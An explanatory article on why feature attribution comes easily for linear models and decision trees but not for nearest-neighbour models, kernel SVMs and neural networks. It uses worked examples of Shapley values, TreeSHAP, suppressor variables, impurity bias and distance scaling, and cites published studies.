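# Why feature attribution is harder for nearest-neighbour models, kernel machines and neural networks than for linear models and trees

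## What does it mean to score the features of a model?

Feature attribution techniques explain a predictive model by giving each input variable, or feature, a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. A feature might be a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel. A bank may need these scores to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, and a biologist may use them to decide which of a thousand genes to test next. Linear models and decision trees seem to supply the scores as a by-product of training, but nearest-neighbour models, support vector machines with curved boundaries and neural networks do not. Researchers often discover this only when they fill in a table of results.

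In *Chronic stress in practice assistants*, Bozorgmehr, Thielmann and Weltermann (2021) trained five models to predict who was under high chronic stress, and tried to rank the most influential variables in each. Their data were survey answers from 550 assistants in 136 German general practices, covering 64 variables about the person and the workplace. For logistic regression they used each variable's coefficient, for the random forest they counted how often its trees chose each variable for a split, and for the neural network they used its weights. They reported that no method existed for the k-nearest-neighbour model or the support vector machine, and their table of rankings omits both. The support vector machine was omitted even though it had the second-highest score, 0.787, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The random forest scored highest, at 0.844, and logistic regression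 lowest, at 0.636.

Bizzotto, Fraulini and colleagues (2024), in *MICROPHERRET*, met the same obstacle in microbiology. They trained classifiers to predict from a microbe's genes whether it can perform a given function, such as breaking down plastic, and they wanted to know which genes drove each prediction. They could not get this from support vector machines with non-linear kernels, because such a kernel moves the data into a space different from the input space. So they trained extra machines with linear kernels only to read off their coefficients. The resulting list of genes describes the linear machines, and a model with a non-linear kernel may rely on different genes.

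Other groups have left the cell empty or filled it with something else. Hathaway, Roth and colleagues (2019), in *Machine-learning to stratify diabetic patients using novel cardiac biomarkers and integrative genomics*, printed "NA" for k-nearest neighbours, and ran their support vector machine with a linear kernel in place of the software's default. In *Prediction of Hearing Help Seeking to Design a Recommendation Module*, the researchers scored each feature for their support vector machine by how well that feature alone separated the two groups of people, which is a fact about the data and would come out the same for any model. *ML-based validation of experimental randomization in learning games* reports chi-square tests and similar statistics for the same reason. When a user of scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, asked how to get feature weights out of an RBF machine,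 the developer Mueller (2020), in *ask a question about weights for features in svc with rbf kernel*, replied: "There is no coef_ for kernel SVMs." (The name coef_ is where the library stores coefficients.)

### The models, and two ways of getting a score

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Logistic regression then turns the sum into a probability. A decision tree applies a series of tests, each on one feature (such as whether age is below 35), and a random forest combines many trees. A k-nearest-neighbour model stores the training examples, finds the k closest to a new case and predicts the most common class among them. Bozorgmehr and colleagues used the ten closest by straight-line distance.

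A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that has the widest possible margin. Its output depends only on the support vectors, the training examples that keep a non-zero coefficient after training. The machine gets a curved boundary by comparing inputs through a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals an inner product in some transformed space. The common choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−γ × squared distance), where γ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance. A neural network passes the input through layers of units, each of which applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

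When researchers write that a model "has no feature importance", they usually mean that none of its fitted parameters can serve as an importance score. They may still compute a score after training, by changing the inputs and watching the output or by analysing the function that the model computes. These post-hoc methods do not need coefficients, and often do not need access to the inside of the model. Hathaway and colleagues used SHAP, the best-known family of post-hoc methods, in the same study that has "NA" in its tables, but they applied it to an ensemble of trees and not to the nearest-neighbour model.

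SHAP also differs from a column of coefficients in that it gives local scores, a separate list for each prediction, whereas a coefficient is a global score, one number for the model's behaviour over all inputs. Bizzotto and colleagues tried SHAP on their neural networks and could not extract a meaningful set of genes. They attributed this to the large number of features, and noted that the most important genes were not consistent across predictions. This inconsistency could occur even if SHAP was working correctly. If the effect of one gene depends on the presence of another (an interaction), the correct local scores differ from genome to genome, and no single ranking fits them all.

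### Compared with what?

Saying that a feature contributed 0.2 to a prediction requires saying what the prediction would have been otherwise. Methods usually do this by comparing the actual input x with a reference point, another input x′. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices: all zeros, the population average, a case drawn from the training data, or a purpose-made input, such as a blurred copy of an image. None of these is neutral. For example, an all-zero image is black, which is still a possible image, but a patient with age zero and blood pressure zero is not a possible patient.

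Most methods then aim for completeness: the scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), the prediction minus the output at the reference point. This fixes the total and leaves open how to divide it. Dividing it requires the model's output when only some of the features count as known, and a trained model cannot run with half its inputs missing. Something has to go in the gaps. A value function v(S) is a rule for doing this, where S is the set of known features. Three rules are in common use:

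- **Fixed reference:** v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere). The unknown features take their values from one reference point.
- **Interventional:** v(S) = the average of f(x on S, z elsewhere), with z drawn from the data. The unknown features take values from real cases, whether or not those values go together with the known ones.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = the average of f(z) over cases z that agree with x on S. The unknown features take only values that occur alongside the known ones.

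Under the last two rules, completeness uses the average output over the data instead of f(x′). Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, note that popular SHAP programs typically use the interventional rule. The interventional and conditional rules give the same scores when the features are independent, but features in real data seldom are.

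The interventional and conditional rules can give very different scores. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) construct a case with two features, a and b, and a model that squares b and ignores a. Nearly all the data consist of the pairs (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, so the average output is about 2.5. A very rare pair, (5, 5), has an output of 25, about 22.5 above the average. The interventional rule credits all of this difference to b. The conditional rule credits about 11.25 to each feature, even though the model never uses a, because learning that a is 5 identifies the rare case and raises the expected output to 25, just as learning b would.

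Each rule has a drawback. The interventional rule feeds the model combinations that may never occur, such as a very large waist on a very thin person, so the scores depend on behaviour that training did little to shape. The conditional rule needs an estimate of how the features vary together, and a crude estimate can make the scores useless. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if the rule conditions on exact matches in the training data, and no other case shares any of x's values, every feature gets the same score whatever the model does.

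Users probably can't choose between formulations by eye. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight that differed only in how they filled in absent features, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the eight improved the reviewers' performance over seeing no explanation, though the explanations did make reviewers more confident.

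### The Shapley value

Given a value function, there remains the problem of dividing the total. The standard answer comes from a 1953 result of Lloyd Shapley's on sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game. Put the features in some order, add them to the known set one at a time, and credit each with the change in v at the moment it joins. Then average over all orders. For d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

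φᵢ = Σ over all sets S without i of ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is what i adds to the set S. The weight in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Sarpong and Commey use the example f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as a fixed reference that supplies the value of any unknown feature. The output is 0 when neither feature or only one is known, and 1 when both are known. Whichever feature becomes known first therefore adds 0, and the second adds 1. Averaged over the two possible orders, each feature contributes one half.

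If we move the reference to (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so it adds nothing in either order, and the scores become 0 and 1. The model and the prediction are the same as before, but the scores now explain the difference from the output at (1, 0), where only x₂ has a different value.

The equal split deserves some suspicion, because nothing in the product determines each feature's share. Neither feature contributes anything alone, and together they produce the whole output. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would also satisfy completeness, but the symmetry axiom rules them out by requiring equal scores for features that are interchangeable in v. Together with completeness, linearity and a zero score for any feature that never changes v, symmetry makes the Shapley value the only possible rule. Symmetry is a reasonable convention about fairness between players, but its effects extend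 well beyond this toy case. Sarpong and Commey recall the proof, which breaks any value function into all-or-nothing pieces, each nonzero only when every feature in a certain group is present, and divides each piece equally within its group. Every interaction in a model is therefore divided this way, however lopsided it may look to a subject expert.

An additive model, whose output is a sum of terms in one feature each, has no such pieces to divide under a fixed reference. For f = x₁ + x₂ at the same input and with reference (0, 0), each feature adds 1 whether it joins first or last. Averaging over orders changes nothing, and any sensible method would give the same answer. For a linear model under the interventional rule the score reduces to βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. (Averaged over the dataset these scores come to exactly zero, so anyone who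 wants a global score from them has to average their sizes and ignore the signs.)

Even in a linear model, the conditional rule makes correlated features share credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studies f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features of mean zero and variance one. If the features are independent, the scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, the scores become 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. When the correlation is nearly perfect, x₂ and x₃ each score about 2.5, even though their coefficients are 2 and 3.

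### Three questions under one word

Much of the dispute over which scores are correct comes from people asking different things. "Importance" can refer to what the model computes, to what would change its output, or to what matters in the world. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate the meanings by asking in each case what it would take for a feature to have none. (They distinguish more than three, since they also treat statistical association and predictive value separately.)

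If scores are meant to describe the model's own computation, a feature the model never uses should score zero. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Body mass index scores zero under the interventional rule. Under the conditional rule it gets some credit, because it correlates with features the model does use. That would mislead someone auditing the formula, but it might help someone who suspects that a model is using proxies for a forbidden variable.

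A feature's local score is its share of a difference in output, and it predicts the effect of changing that feature only in special cases. In the product example, each feature scores one half at (1, 1), yet setting either one to 0 removes the whole output. At (0, 0), changing either feature alone does nothing, even though the function depends on both. Linear models are one of the special cases. Chen and colleagues took a logistic regression for loan default and reset each applicant's features to the average, in order of score. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with interventional scores than with conditional ones. This was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change that such a reset produces. The score does not show whether the applicant could make that change.

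A model's formula can be a poor guide to the process that generated the data. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true genes, because it spread credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Spreading credit this way is a fault when auditing the formula, but it helps when looking for the genes that drive the response. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) also distinguishes a feature's usefulness to one particular model from its role in the process that generated the data.

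However, spreading credit among correlated features does not identify causes. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a chain in which X causes M and M causes Y. Once M is known, X adds nothing to a prediction of Y, so a good model may ignore X even though intervening on X would change Y.

The chronic-stress study shows how easily these questions are confused. "Too much work" ranked first in both the forest and the neural network, and Bozorgmehr and colleagues concluded that interventions should primarily address the workplace characteristics they had identified. That may be good advice, but the data came from a single survey, and the questionnaire that defined chronic stress includes a question about how often the work gets too much. A model that relies heavily on this feature could be using the answer to one version of a question to predict the answer to another, and the ranking would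 look the same whether or not a lighter workload reduces stress.

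## Why do linear models and decision trees supply feature scores, and how far can they be trusted?

A linear model adds up one term per feature, so its output is already divided among the features. Take f = 3 + 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ averages 0 in the data and x₂ averages 2. The output is 1 at the averages and 4 for the case (2, 3). Feature 1 is 2 above its mean and has a coefficient of 2, so it contributes 4. Feature 2 is 1 above its mean and has a coefficient of −1, so it contributes −1. The contributions add up to the change of 3. These scores follow the interventional rule, which in any linear model gives feature j a score of wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where wⱼ is its coefficient and μⱼ is its mean. No other feature appears in this expression, so the score of x₁ does not depend on the value of x₂.

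*Lecture 12* of a University of British Columbia machine-learning course demonstrates this with a linear model of house prices. Changing one house's exterior quality from "good" to "excellent" raised its predicted price by $4,236.97, exactly the coefficient. The same model predicts a price about $191,000 lower if a house has a clay or tile roof. According to the notes, the model does compute its predictions this way, but actual house prices don't follow these rules.

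For a global score, analysts often use the t-statistic, a coefficient divided by its standard error. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, show that using this score amounts to measuring how much the output varies with each feature, provided the features are independent and spread evenly over the same range. In their example, y = 1 + 3x₁ − 5x₂ plus a little noise, the second feature is 5/3 times as influential as the first. However, the t-statistic also depends on how precisely the data determine the coefficient, so it tends to grow with sample size even if the coefficient stays the same.

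### Curves instead of straight lines

The terms don't have to be linear. A generalized additive model, or GAM, has the form

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

where each "shape function" fⱼ can be any curve. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats linear models as a special case of this form. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, list splines, polynomials and neural networks among the possible curves. Feature j contributes fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the data, or minus its value at a fixed reference point. For example, with f = x₁² − x₂, moving from (1, 0) to (3, 1) raises the output from 1 to 8. Feature 1 accounts for 9 − 1 = 8 of the change and feature 2 for −1, whichever of them changes first. Averaging the sizes of the contributions over the training set gives a global score. In a classifier the terms usually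 add up to log odds, as in logistic regression, so the contributions are not in percentage points.

So a non-linear model can still supply feature scores, as long as it has no interactions between features. A pure GAM has none, which makes it less accurate when the data contain them. A common compromise, the GA²M, adds some terms that each combine two features. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of this type on TALENT, a large benchmark of tabular datasets, against 29 other methods for regression and 32 for classification. It ranked in the top third in both, so limiting interactions to pairs may reduce accuracy less than people assume.

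The pair terms bring back the problem of dividing credit, though. Zhang and colleagues give the function min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂. Each feature's own term slopes down, yet a small increase in the smaller feature raises the output by 0.9 times that increase. The same function can be written as 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5|x₁ − x₂|, where each feature's own term slopes up. Plots of the single-feature terms could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Some methods remove this freedom by requiring each pair term to average to zero over each of its features. This makes the plots comparable between fits, but it is a convention, and credit can still shift between correlated features with little effect on the predictions.

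Pair terms can also be too complicated to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, finds that popular GA²M methods learn surfaces with contours too irregular for a practitioner to check against domain knowledge. Koike restricts each pair term to a single smooth bump, and the resulting models came close to the accuracy of unrestricted GA²Ms on six benchmarks.

### Changing the units

Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, point out that a coefficient's size is arbitrary. Multiplying a feature by 100 and dividing its coefficient by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, a model that adds 50 for each metre of height adds 0.5 for each centimetre, so switching to centimetres moves height down a ranking by coefficient size.

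This objection applies to the bare coefficient and not to the contribution wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), in which the units cancel. (It also assumes that the model is already trained. Changing the units before training can change the predictions if the training method penalises large coefficients, as the lasso does.)

The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. In the house-price model, lot area has a standard deviation of 8,994 square feet and a standardised coefficient of $5,118, so an extra square foot adds about 57 cents to the predicted price. The standardised coefficient can be compared with the one for number of bedrooms, but it depends on how much lot sizes vary in this dataset. In a town where all lots are about the same size, the same formula would give lot area a much lower rank.

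### Credit for cancelling noise

A feature can also have a large coefficient without being related to the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine a brain recording with two channels. Channel 1 records the signal of interest plus noise from the heartbeat (x₁ = s + d), while channel 2 records only the heartbeat (x₂ = d). The best predictor of s is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. Its coefficients are 1 and −1, so by size the channels look equally important, even though channel 2 contains none of the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

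The local scores look even odder. Suppose s and d both average zero, and in one recording s = 1 and d = 5. Then x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5, and the contributions are 6 and −5. They add up to the correct prediction of 1, but each is several times larger in magnitude than the prediction.

Channel 2 still receives credit under the conditional rule. If s and d are independent and normally distributed with variances 1 and 25, the conditional Shapley values are about 0.62 for channel 1 and 0.38 for channel 2. Channel 2 receives credit because the Shapley value averages over both orders in which the inputs can be learned. Learning x₂ first reveals nothing about s, but learning it after x₁ turns a poor estimate of s into a perfect one.

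The suppressor can get the larger coefficient. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 has 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Outside neuroimaging, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately, even if the disease is equally common in men and women.

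Giving channel 2 credit correctly describes the model's computation, because without that channel the heartbeat would swamp the prediction. But a reader would be wrong to take "important to the model" to mean "related to the target". That mistake would be serious for a surgeon deciding which brain tissue to spare.

To show which features carry the signal, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the two-channel case, the output is s, which covaries with x₁ but not with d, so channel 2 scores zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives a score of zero for the suppressor in a related classification problem too, but finds that permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures the loss of accuracy, still assigns it importance.

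For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, however, a feature's covariance with the output equals its covariance with the target, so anyone could compute the corrected scores without training the model. The one-feature-at-a-time statistics that some researchers report for support vector machines have the same limitation. The corrected scores can also be nonzero for a feature that the model doesn't use, if it correlates with one that the model does use.

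GAMs have the same problem, since a shape function can be steep purely because it cancels noise. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the covariance correction to GAMs. In hospital mortality data, Clark and colleagues identify one feature that predicts death on its own but is unused in the full model, one that the model uses although it is uninformative, and one that the model uses in the opposite direction from the feature's own association with death.

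Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, conclude that no trained model, however simple, has a single correct interpretation without knowledge of how its data arose. In one of their examples, a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute because the attribute predicts job performance in the data, or because the model is subtracting the attribute's influence from another feature. An auditor cannot tell which from the coefficient alone, and would probably want to respond differently in each case.

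### What a tree records

A tree has no coefficients, but training leaves a record of how much each split helped. The usual score is the decrease in impurity, where impurity measures how mixed the outcomes are among the training cases at a node. For classification it is typically the Gini index, H = 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of class k. For regression it is the variance. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, write the gain from splitting node m into a left node l and a right node r as

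Δ(m) = ω_m H(m) − ω_l H(l) − ω_r H(r)

where ω is the share of all training cases that reach the node. A feature's score is the sum of Δ over every split that uses it, and a forest averages this over its trees. For example, suppose that half of 100 borrowers default, and a split on income produces two groups of 50 with default rates of 20% and 80%. The Gini index falls from 0.5 to 0.32, so income earns 0.18.

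A decision tree's feature scores are all positive, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. A single sign couldn't always show this, because a tree may raise its prediction for middle-aged people and lower it for both the young and the old.

A larger problem is that the scores come from the same data that the tree used to choose its splits. Among n cases, a continuous feature offers n − 1 places to split and a yes/no feature offers one. The best of many useless splits will usually look better than a single useless split. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) simulated 120 cases with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, which had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. The outcome was a coin flip, so all five features should have scored the same. Over 1,000 runs, the impurity score strongly favoured the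 continuous feature and those with many categories. Counting how often the trees split on each feature, as Bozorgmehr and colleagues did for chronic stress, was also biased.

The bias can hide real effects. Zhou and Hooker ran a similar simulation in which only the yes/no feature carried information about a yes/no outcome. That feature ranked first on average only when its correlation with the outcome exceeded about 0.2. The bias is worst in deep trees with small leaves, according to *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019).

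*Just add noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) proved that the bias does not go away with more data. If no feature is related to the outcome, the probability that a tree's first split uses a continuous feature approaches 1 as the sample grows. The paper also works out a case with real effects, y = x + z + noise, where x is continuous, z is either −1 or 1, and all three parts have a variance of 1. The two features matter equally, but in a fully grown tree the score for x approaches 2/3 and the score for z approaches 1/3. One split on z removes all of z's variance, so the tree can then reduce the remaining impurity only by splitting on x, and x gets credit for fitting the noise.

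Their remedy is to add a tiny random number to each categorical feature, so that it has as many possible split points as a continuous one. Both scores then approach 1/2. In the simplest of their simulations with 25 continuous and 25 yes/no features, a relevant feature outscored an irrelevant one 94% of the time, up from 80%. Prediction error on 51 real datasets barely changed. But the scores still include noise, which is now split equally between the two features.

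Zhou and Hooker instead measure the improvement on cases that the tree did not train on, which gives a useless feature an expected score of zero. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer another correction that adds almost no computing time. Uncorrected scores remain common mostly because software reports them by default.

### The exclusive-or tree

None of these corrections helps with another fault, which appears when features matter only together. An example is the exclusive-or function of two features, a and b, that are each 0 or 1. The outcome is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and all four combinations of a and b are assumed to be equally common.

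At the top of the tree the Gini index is 0.5. Splitting on a produces two groups, each still half zeros and half ones, so the index stays at 0.5 and a scores 0. Splitting each group on b then separates the outcomes perfectly, so b scores 0.5. The scores differ even though the function is symmetric in the two features and a model given only one of them could only guess. The first split was a tie, and splitting on b first would have reversed the scores. Averaging over a forest should roughly even them out, since the feature used first varies by chance from tree to tree.

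Shapley values do not have this fault. For the input (1, 0), the output is 1 and the average is 0.5. Learning either feature first leaves the expected output at 0.5, and then learning the other raises it to 1, so each feature scores 0.25. Shapley values satisfy consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds more. Sarpong and Commey note that impurity scores violate this requirement.

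### How TreeSHAP works

The Shapley formula runs over all sets of features, and 30 features form more than a billion sets. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) observes that exact computation is generally feasible only when a model has structure to exploit. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, exploits the structure of trees.

TreeSHAP first needs a way to run the tree with features missing. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes the path-dependent value function it uses. At a split on a known feature, the function follows the branch that the input takes. If the feature is missing, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way.

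Suppose that 100 people have two yes/no features, where 20 people have both, 20 have only a, 10 have only b and 50 have neither. A tree outputs 10 for people with both features and 0 for everyone else. It tests a first, then tests b among the 40 people who have a. To score the features for a person with both, consider the path to the one leaf with a non-zero output:

- If a is unknown, 40 of 100 people take the branch towards the leaf, a factor of 0.4. If a is known, the factor is 1.
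- If b is unknown, 20 of those 40 continue to the leaf, a factor of 0.5. If b is known, the factor is 1.

Multiplying the leaf's output by these factors gives 2 when neither feature is known, 5 when only *a* is known, 4 when only *b* is known, and 10 when both are. So *a* adds 3 if it is revealed first and 6 if it is revealed second, an average of 4.5. Feature *b* adds 2 if revealed first and 5 if revealed second, an average of 3.5. The scores add up to 8, the difference between the prediction of 10 and the average output of 2.

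Each leaf contributes its output multiplied by one factor for each feature on its path, and a factor becomes 0 when the feature's known value leads away from the leaf. Features that are not on the path have no effect on that leaf. Because Shapley values are additive, TreeSHAP can compute them for each leaf separately and add the results over all leaves and trees.

A path with 20 different features still has about a million sets. But the weight of a set in the Shapley formula depends only on its size, so the algorithm needs just one total per size. It gets these totals by multiplying out a polynomial with one bracket per feature:

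(0.4 + t)(0.5 + t) = 0.2 + 0.9t + t²

The coefficient of t adds up the sets with one known feature, 0.5 for a and 0.4 for b. Each extra feature on the path adds one multiplication, whereas it would double the time needed to list the sets. To score a, the algorithm removes a's bracket, which leaves 0.5 + t. It weights the two coefficients by ½ each, which gives 0.75, then multiplies this by the leaf's output and by the change in a's factor: 0.75 × 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 4.5, as before. According to Sarpong and Commey, the running time grows as TLD² for T trees with L leaves each and depth D.

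UBC's notes check the total of the scores for an ensemble of boosted trees that predicts income. The model's average output is −2.336. Adding one person's scores for all 85 input columns to that average gives −4.873, exactly the model's output for that person.

Later algorithms slow down less as trees get deeper. One is Linear TreeShap. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes an early version whose running time grows as LD per tree but which is less numerically stable than the final version. Two papers from 2026 replace the polynomial arithmetic with an integral. They let every other feature be known with probability t, compute the expected gain from adding a, and average it over t from 0 to 1. For our leaf, the gain is 6 × (0.5 + 0.5t), which averages to 4.5. Because the gain is a polynomial in t, evaluating it at a few well-chosen points gives the exact integral. The number of points needed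 is only half the number of features on the path. *QuadraSHAP* applies this method to products in general, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) applies it to trees and to interactions of any order.

### Which question TreeSHAP answers

The path-dependent value function is a mixture of the interventional and conditional rules, and the order of the tests determines the mixture. When only a is known, the example tree averages over b among the people who have a, as the conditional rule would. When only b is known, it averages over a among all 100 people, as the interventional rule would. A tree that tests b first computes exactly the same function, but it gives different scores:

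| Value function | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests a first | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests b first | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Interventional | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Conditional | 3.2 | 4.8 |

All four rows are exact Shapley values for the same person, and each adds up to 8. The two path-dependent rows rank the features differently, although the function and the data are identical. A random forest restricts each split to a random selection of features, so it probably contains trees of both kinds, and its path-dependent scores average over them.

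*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) reports the criticism that nobody has a good theoretical account of what TreeSHAP's values estimate. It proposes TreeHFD, which splits a tree ensemble into terms for single features, pairs of features and so on, each defined precisely from the data's distribution. A simpler option is TreeSHAP's interventional mode, which gives 3.5 and 4.5 for both trees but, as usual with that rule, relies on unrealistic inputs.

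## Why does nearest-neighbour voting give no weight per feature?

A decision tree at least keeps a record of its splits. A k-nearest-neighbour model has no comparable record, because training it consists only of storing the examples and their labels, as Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, describe. The computation happens when a new case x arrives:

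1. Measure the distance from x to every stored example z. The usual choice is straight-line distance, whose square is Σⱼ (xⱼ − zⱼ)².
2. Sort the examples by distance.
3. Keep the k nearest.
4. Count their labels and predict the most common one.

Features appear only in the first step, the distance calculation. The squared distance is a sum with one term per feature, so we can see what each feature contributes to it. But the sort uses only the totals, the cut at k uses only the order, and the count uses only the labels. With k = 10, as in the chronic-stress study, the share of votes for a class can take only eleven values.

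In a small case with k = 1 and two features, the model has stored a positive example at (1, 2) and a negative one at (3, 1). The input is x = (0, 0).

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative example | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Positive example | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Difference | 8 | −3 | 5 |

The positive example is closer, so the prediction is positive. Feature 1 favours this result by 8 and feature 2 opposes it by 3.

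Someone who could see only the prediction might try to recover this by changing each feature slightly. That would not work. If feature 1 rises from 0, the prediction stays positive until 1.25 and then switches to negative. If feature 2 falls, the switch comes at −2.5. The output is a step function, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the steps, where the slope doesn't exist. A method that scored features by the slope of the output would therefore give both features zero. (Some versions of the model give nearer neighbours a larger vote. Their output can change gradually, but only where the neighbours disagree.)

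### Units act as weights

Doubling the values of feature 2, for instance by recording it in units half the size, moves the stored examples to (1, 4) and (3, 2). The squared distances become 17 and 13, and the prediction switches to negative. Any factor above about 1.63 has this effect. Unlike a linear model, a nearest-neighbour model has no coefficient that could be halved to compensate.

For two cases drawn at random, the average squared difference in a feature is twice the feature's variance. A feature with 100 times the standard deviation of another therefore contributes 10,000 times as much to the average squared distance, even if it is unrelated to the outcome. *Importance of Feature Scaling*, a page in scikit-learn's documentation, shows this effect with two measurements of wine: proline, with values up to about 1,000, and hue, with values between 1 and 10. Proline almost entirely determines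 which wines count as neighbours. When the features are standardised by dividing each by its standard deviation, both matter and the decision boundary looks completely different.

Rescaling features can greatly change the accuracy of nearest neighbours. Pinheiro, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, compared 12 ways of rescaling features across 14 algorithms and 16 datasets. When the task was to sort dry beans into seven classes using 16 features, standardisation raised the accuracy of nearest neighbours from 0.711 to 0.922. A random forest scored about 0.92 with or without it, because a tree's splits depend only on the order of a feature's values.

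Standardisation still builds a weighting into the distance, because it gives every feature the same average contribution, even features that are pure noise. A tree can avoid splitting on a useless feature, but the distance formula includes every feature. The scikit-learn developers warn that rescaling can therefore make predictions worse if the features with small values were the uninformative ones. In *The Impact of Feature Scaling*, standardisation lowered the share of variance that nearest neighbours explained in an abalone dataset from 0.516 to 0.466. *Mathematical Formulation and Comparative Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports a similar loss in predicting whether land suits maize, where rescaling every feature to the same range cut accuracy from 96.74% to 93.87%.

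So there is a sense in which the model does have feature weights, namely the scale factors. But in the ordinary procedure the analyst sets them before the model has used a single label, and ranking features by them would only return the analyst's own choices. (Some methods learn the distance from labelled data, which does produce fitted weights.)

### Comparing two neighbours

The difference of 5 in the first table splits into 8 and −3 without any convention for dividing credit, because squared distance has no interactions between features. The same is true for any fixed pair of examples. If p is the positive example, n the negative one and m the point halfway between them, then

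(squared distance to n) − (squared distance to p) = Σⱼ 2(pⱼ − nⱼ)(xⱼ − mⱼ)

This is a linear model. In the example it is 5 − 4x₁ + 2x₂, so the coefficients are −4 and 2. The scores of 8 and −3 are these coefficients times the difference between x and the midpoint (2, 1.5) in each feature. The midpoint is therefore the reference point. The two examples tie there, and the scores explain why they don't tie at x.

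With only these two stored examples, the model would be a linear classifier, and the coefficients would describe it completely. Suppose we add a second negative example at (1, −4). Its squared distance from (0, 0) is 17, so it changes nothing there. But for an input at (0, −3), it is the nearest negative example, and the comparison with the positive one becomes 12 + 12x₂. Feature 1, which was the more influential feature at (0, 0), now has a coefficient of zero.

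Nearest-neighbour voting has no single weight per feature because sorting selects different examples for different inputs. A model with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples has a million possible pairs, each with its own coefficients and midpoint. Many of these pairs will never decide a prediction, but among those that do, the feature that matters in one need not matter in another.

Voting with a larger k changes this less than one might expect. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) describes the vote between two classes as a ball growing around the input. For k = 5, the first class to have three examples inside the ball wins. The result therefore depends on whether the third-nearest positive example or the third-nearest negative one is closer, and that comparison again splits by feature. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers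 by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) goes further and rewrites the whole model as a neural network with linear units, so that explanation methods for networks apply to it.

### Explaining by showing the neighbours

Some researchers think a nearest-neighbour model needs no feature scores. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, class it as transparent, along with linear models and single decision trees, and mark post-hoc analysis as "Not needed". They consider such analysis necessary for tree ensembles, support vector machines and neural networks. In their view, nearest-neighbour prediction resembles how people decide from experience, by recalling how similar cases turned out.

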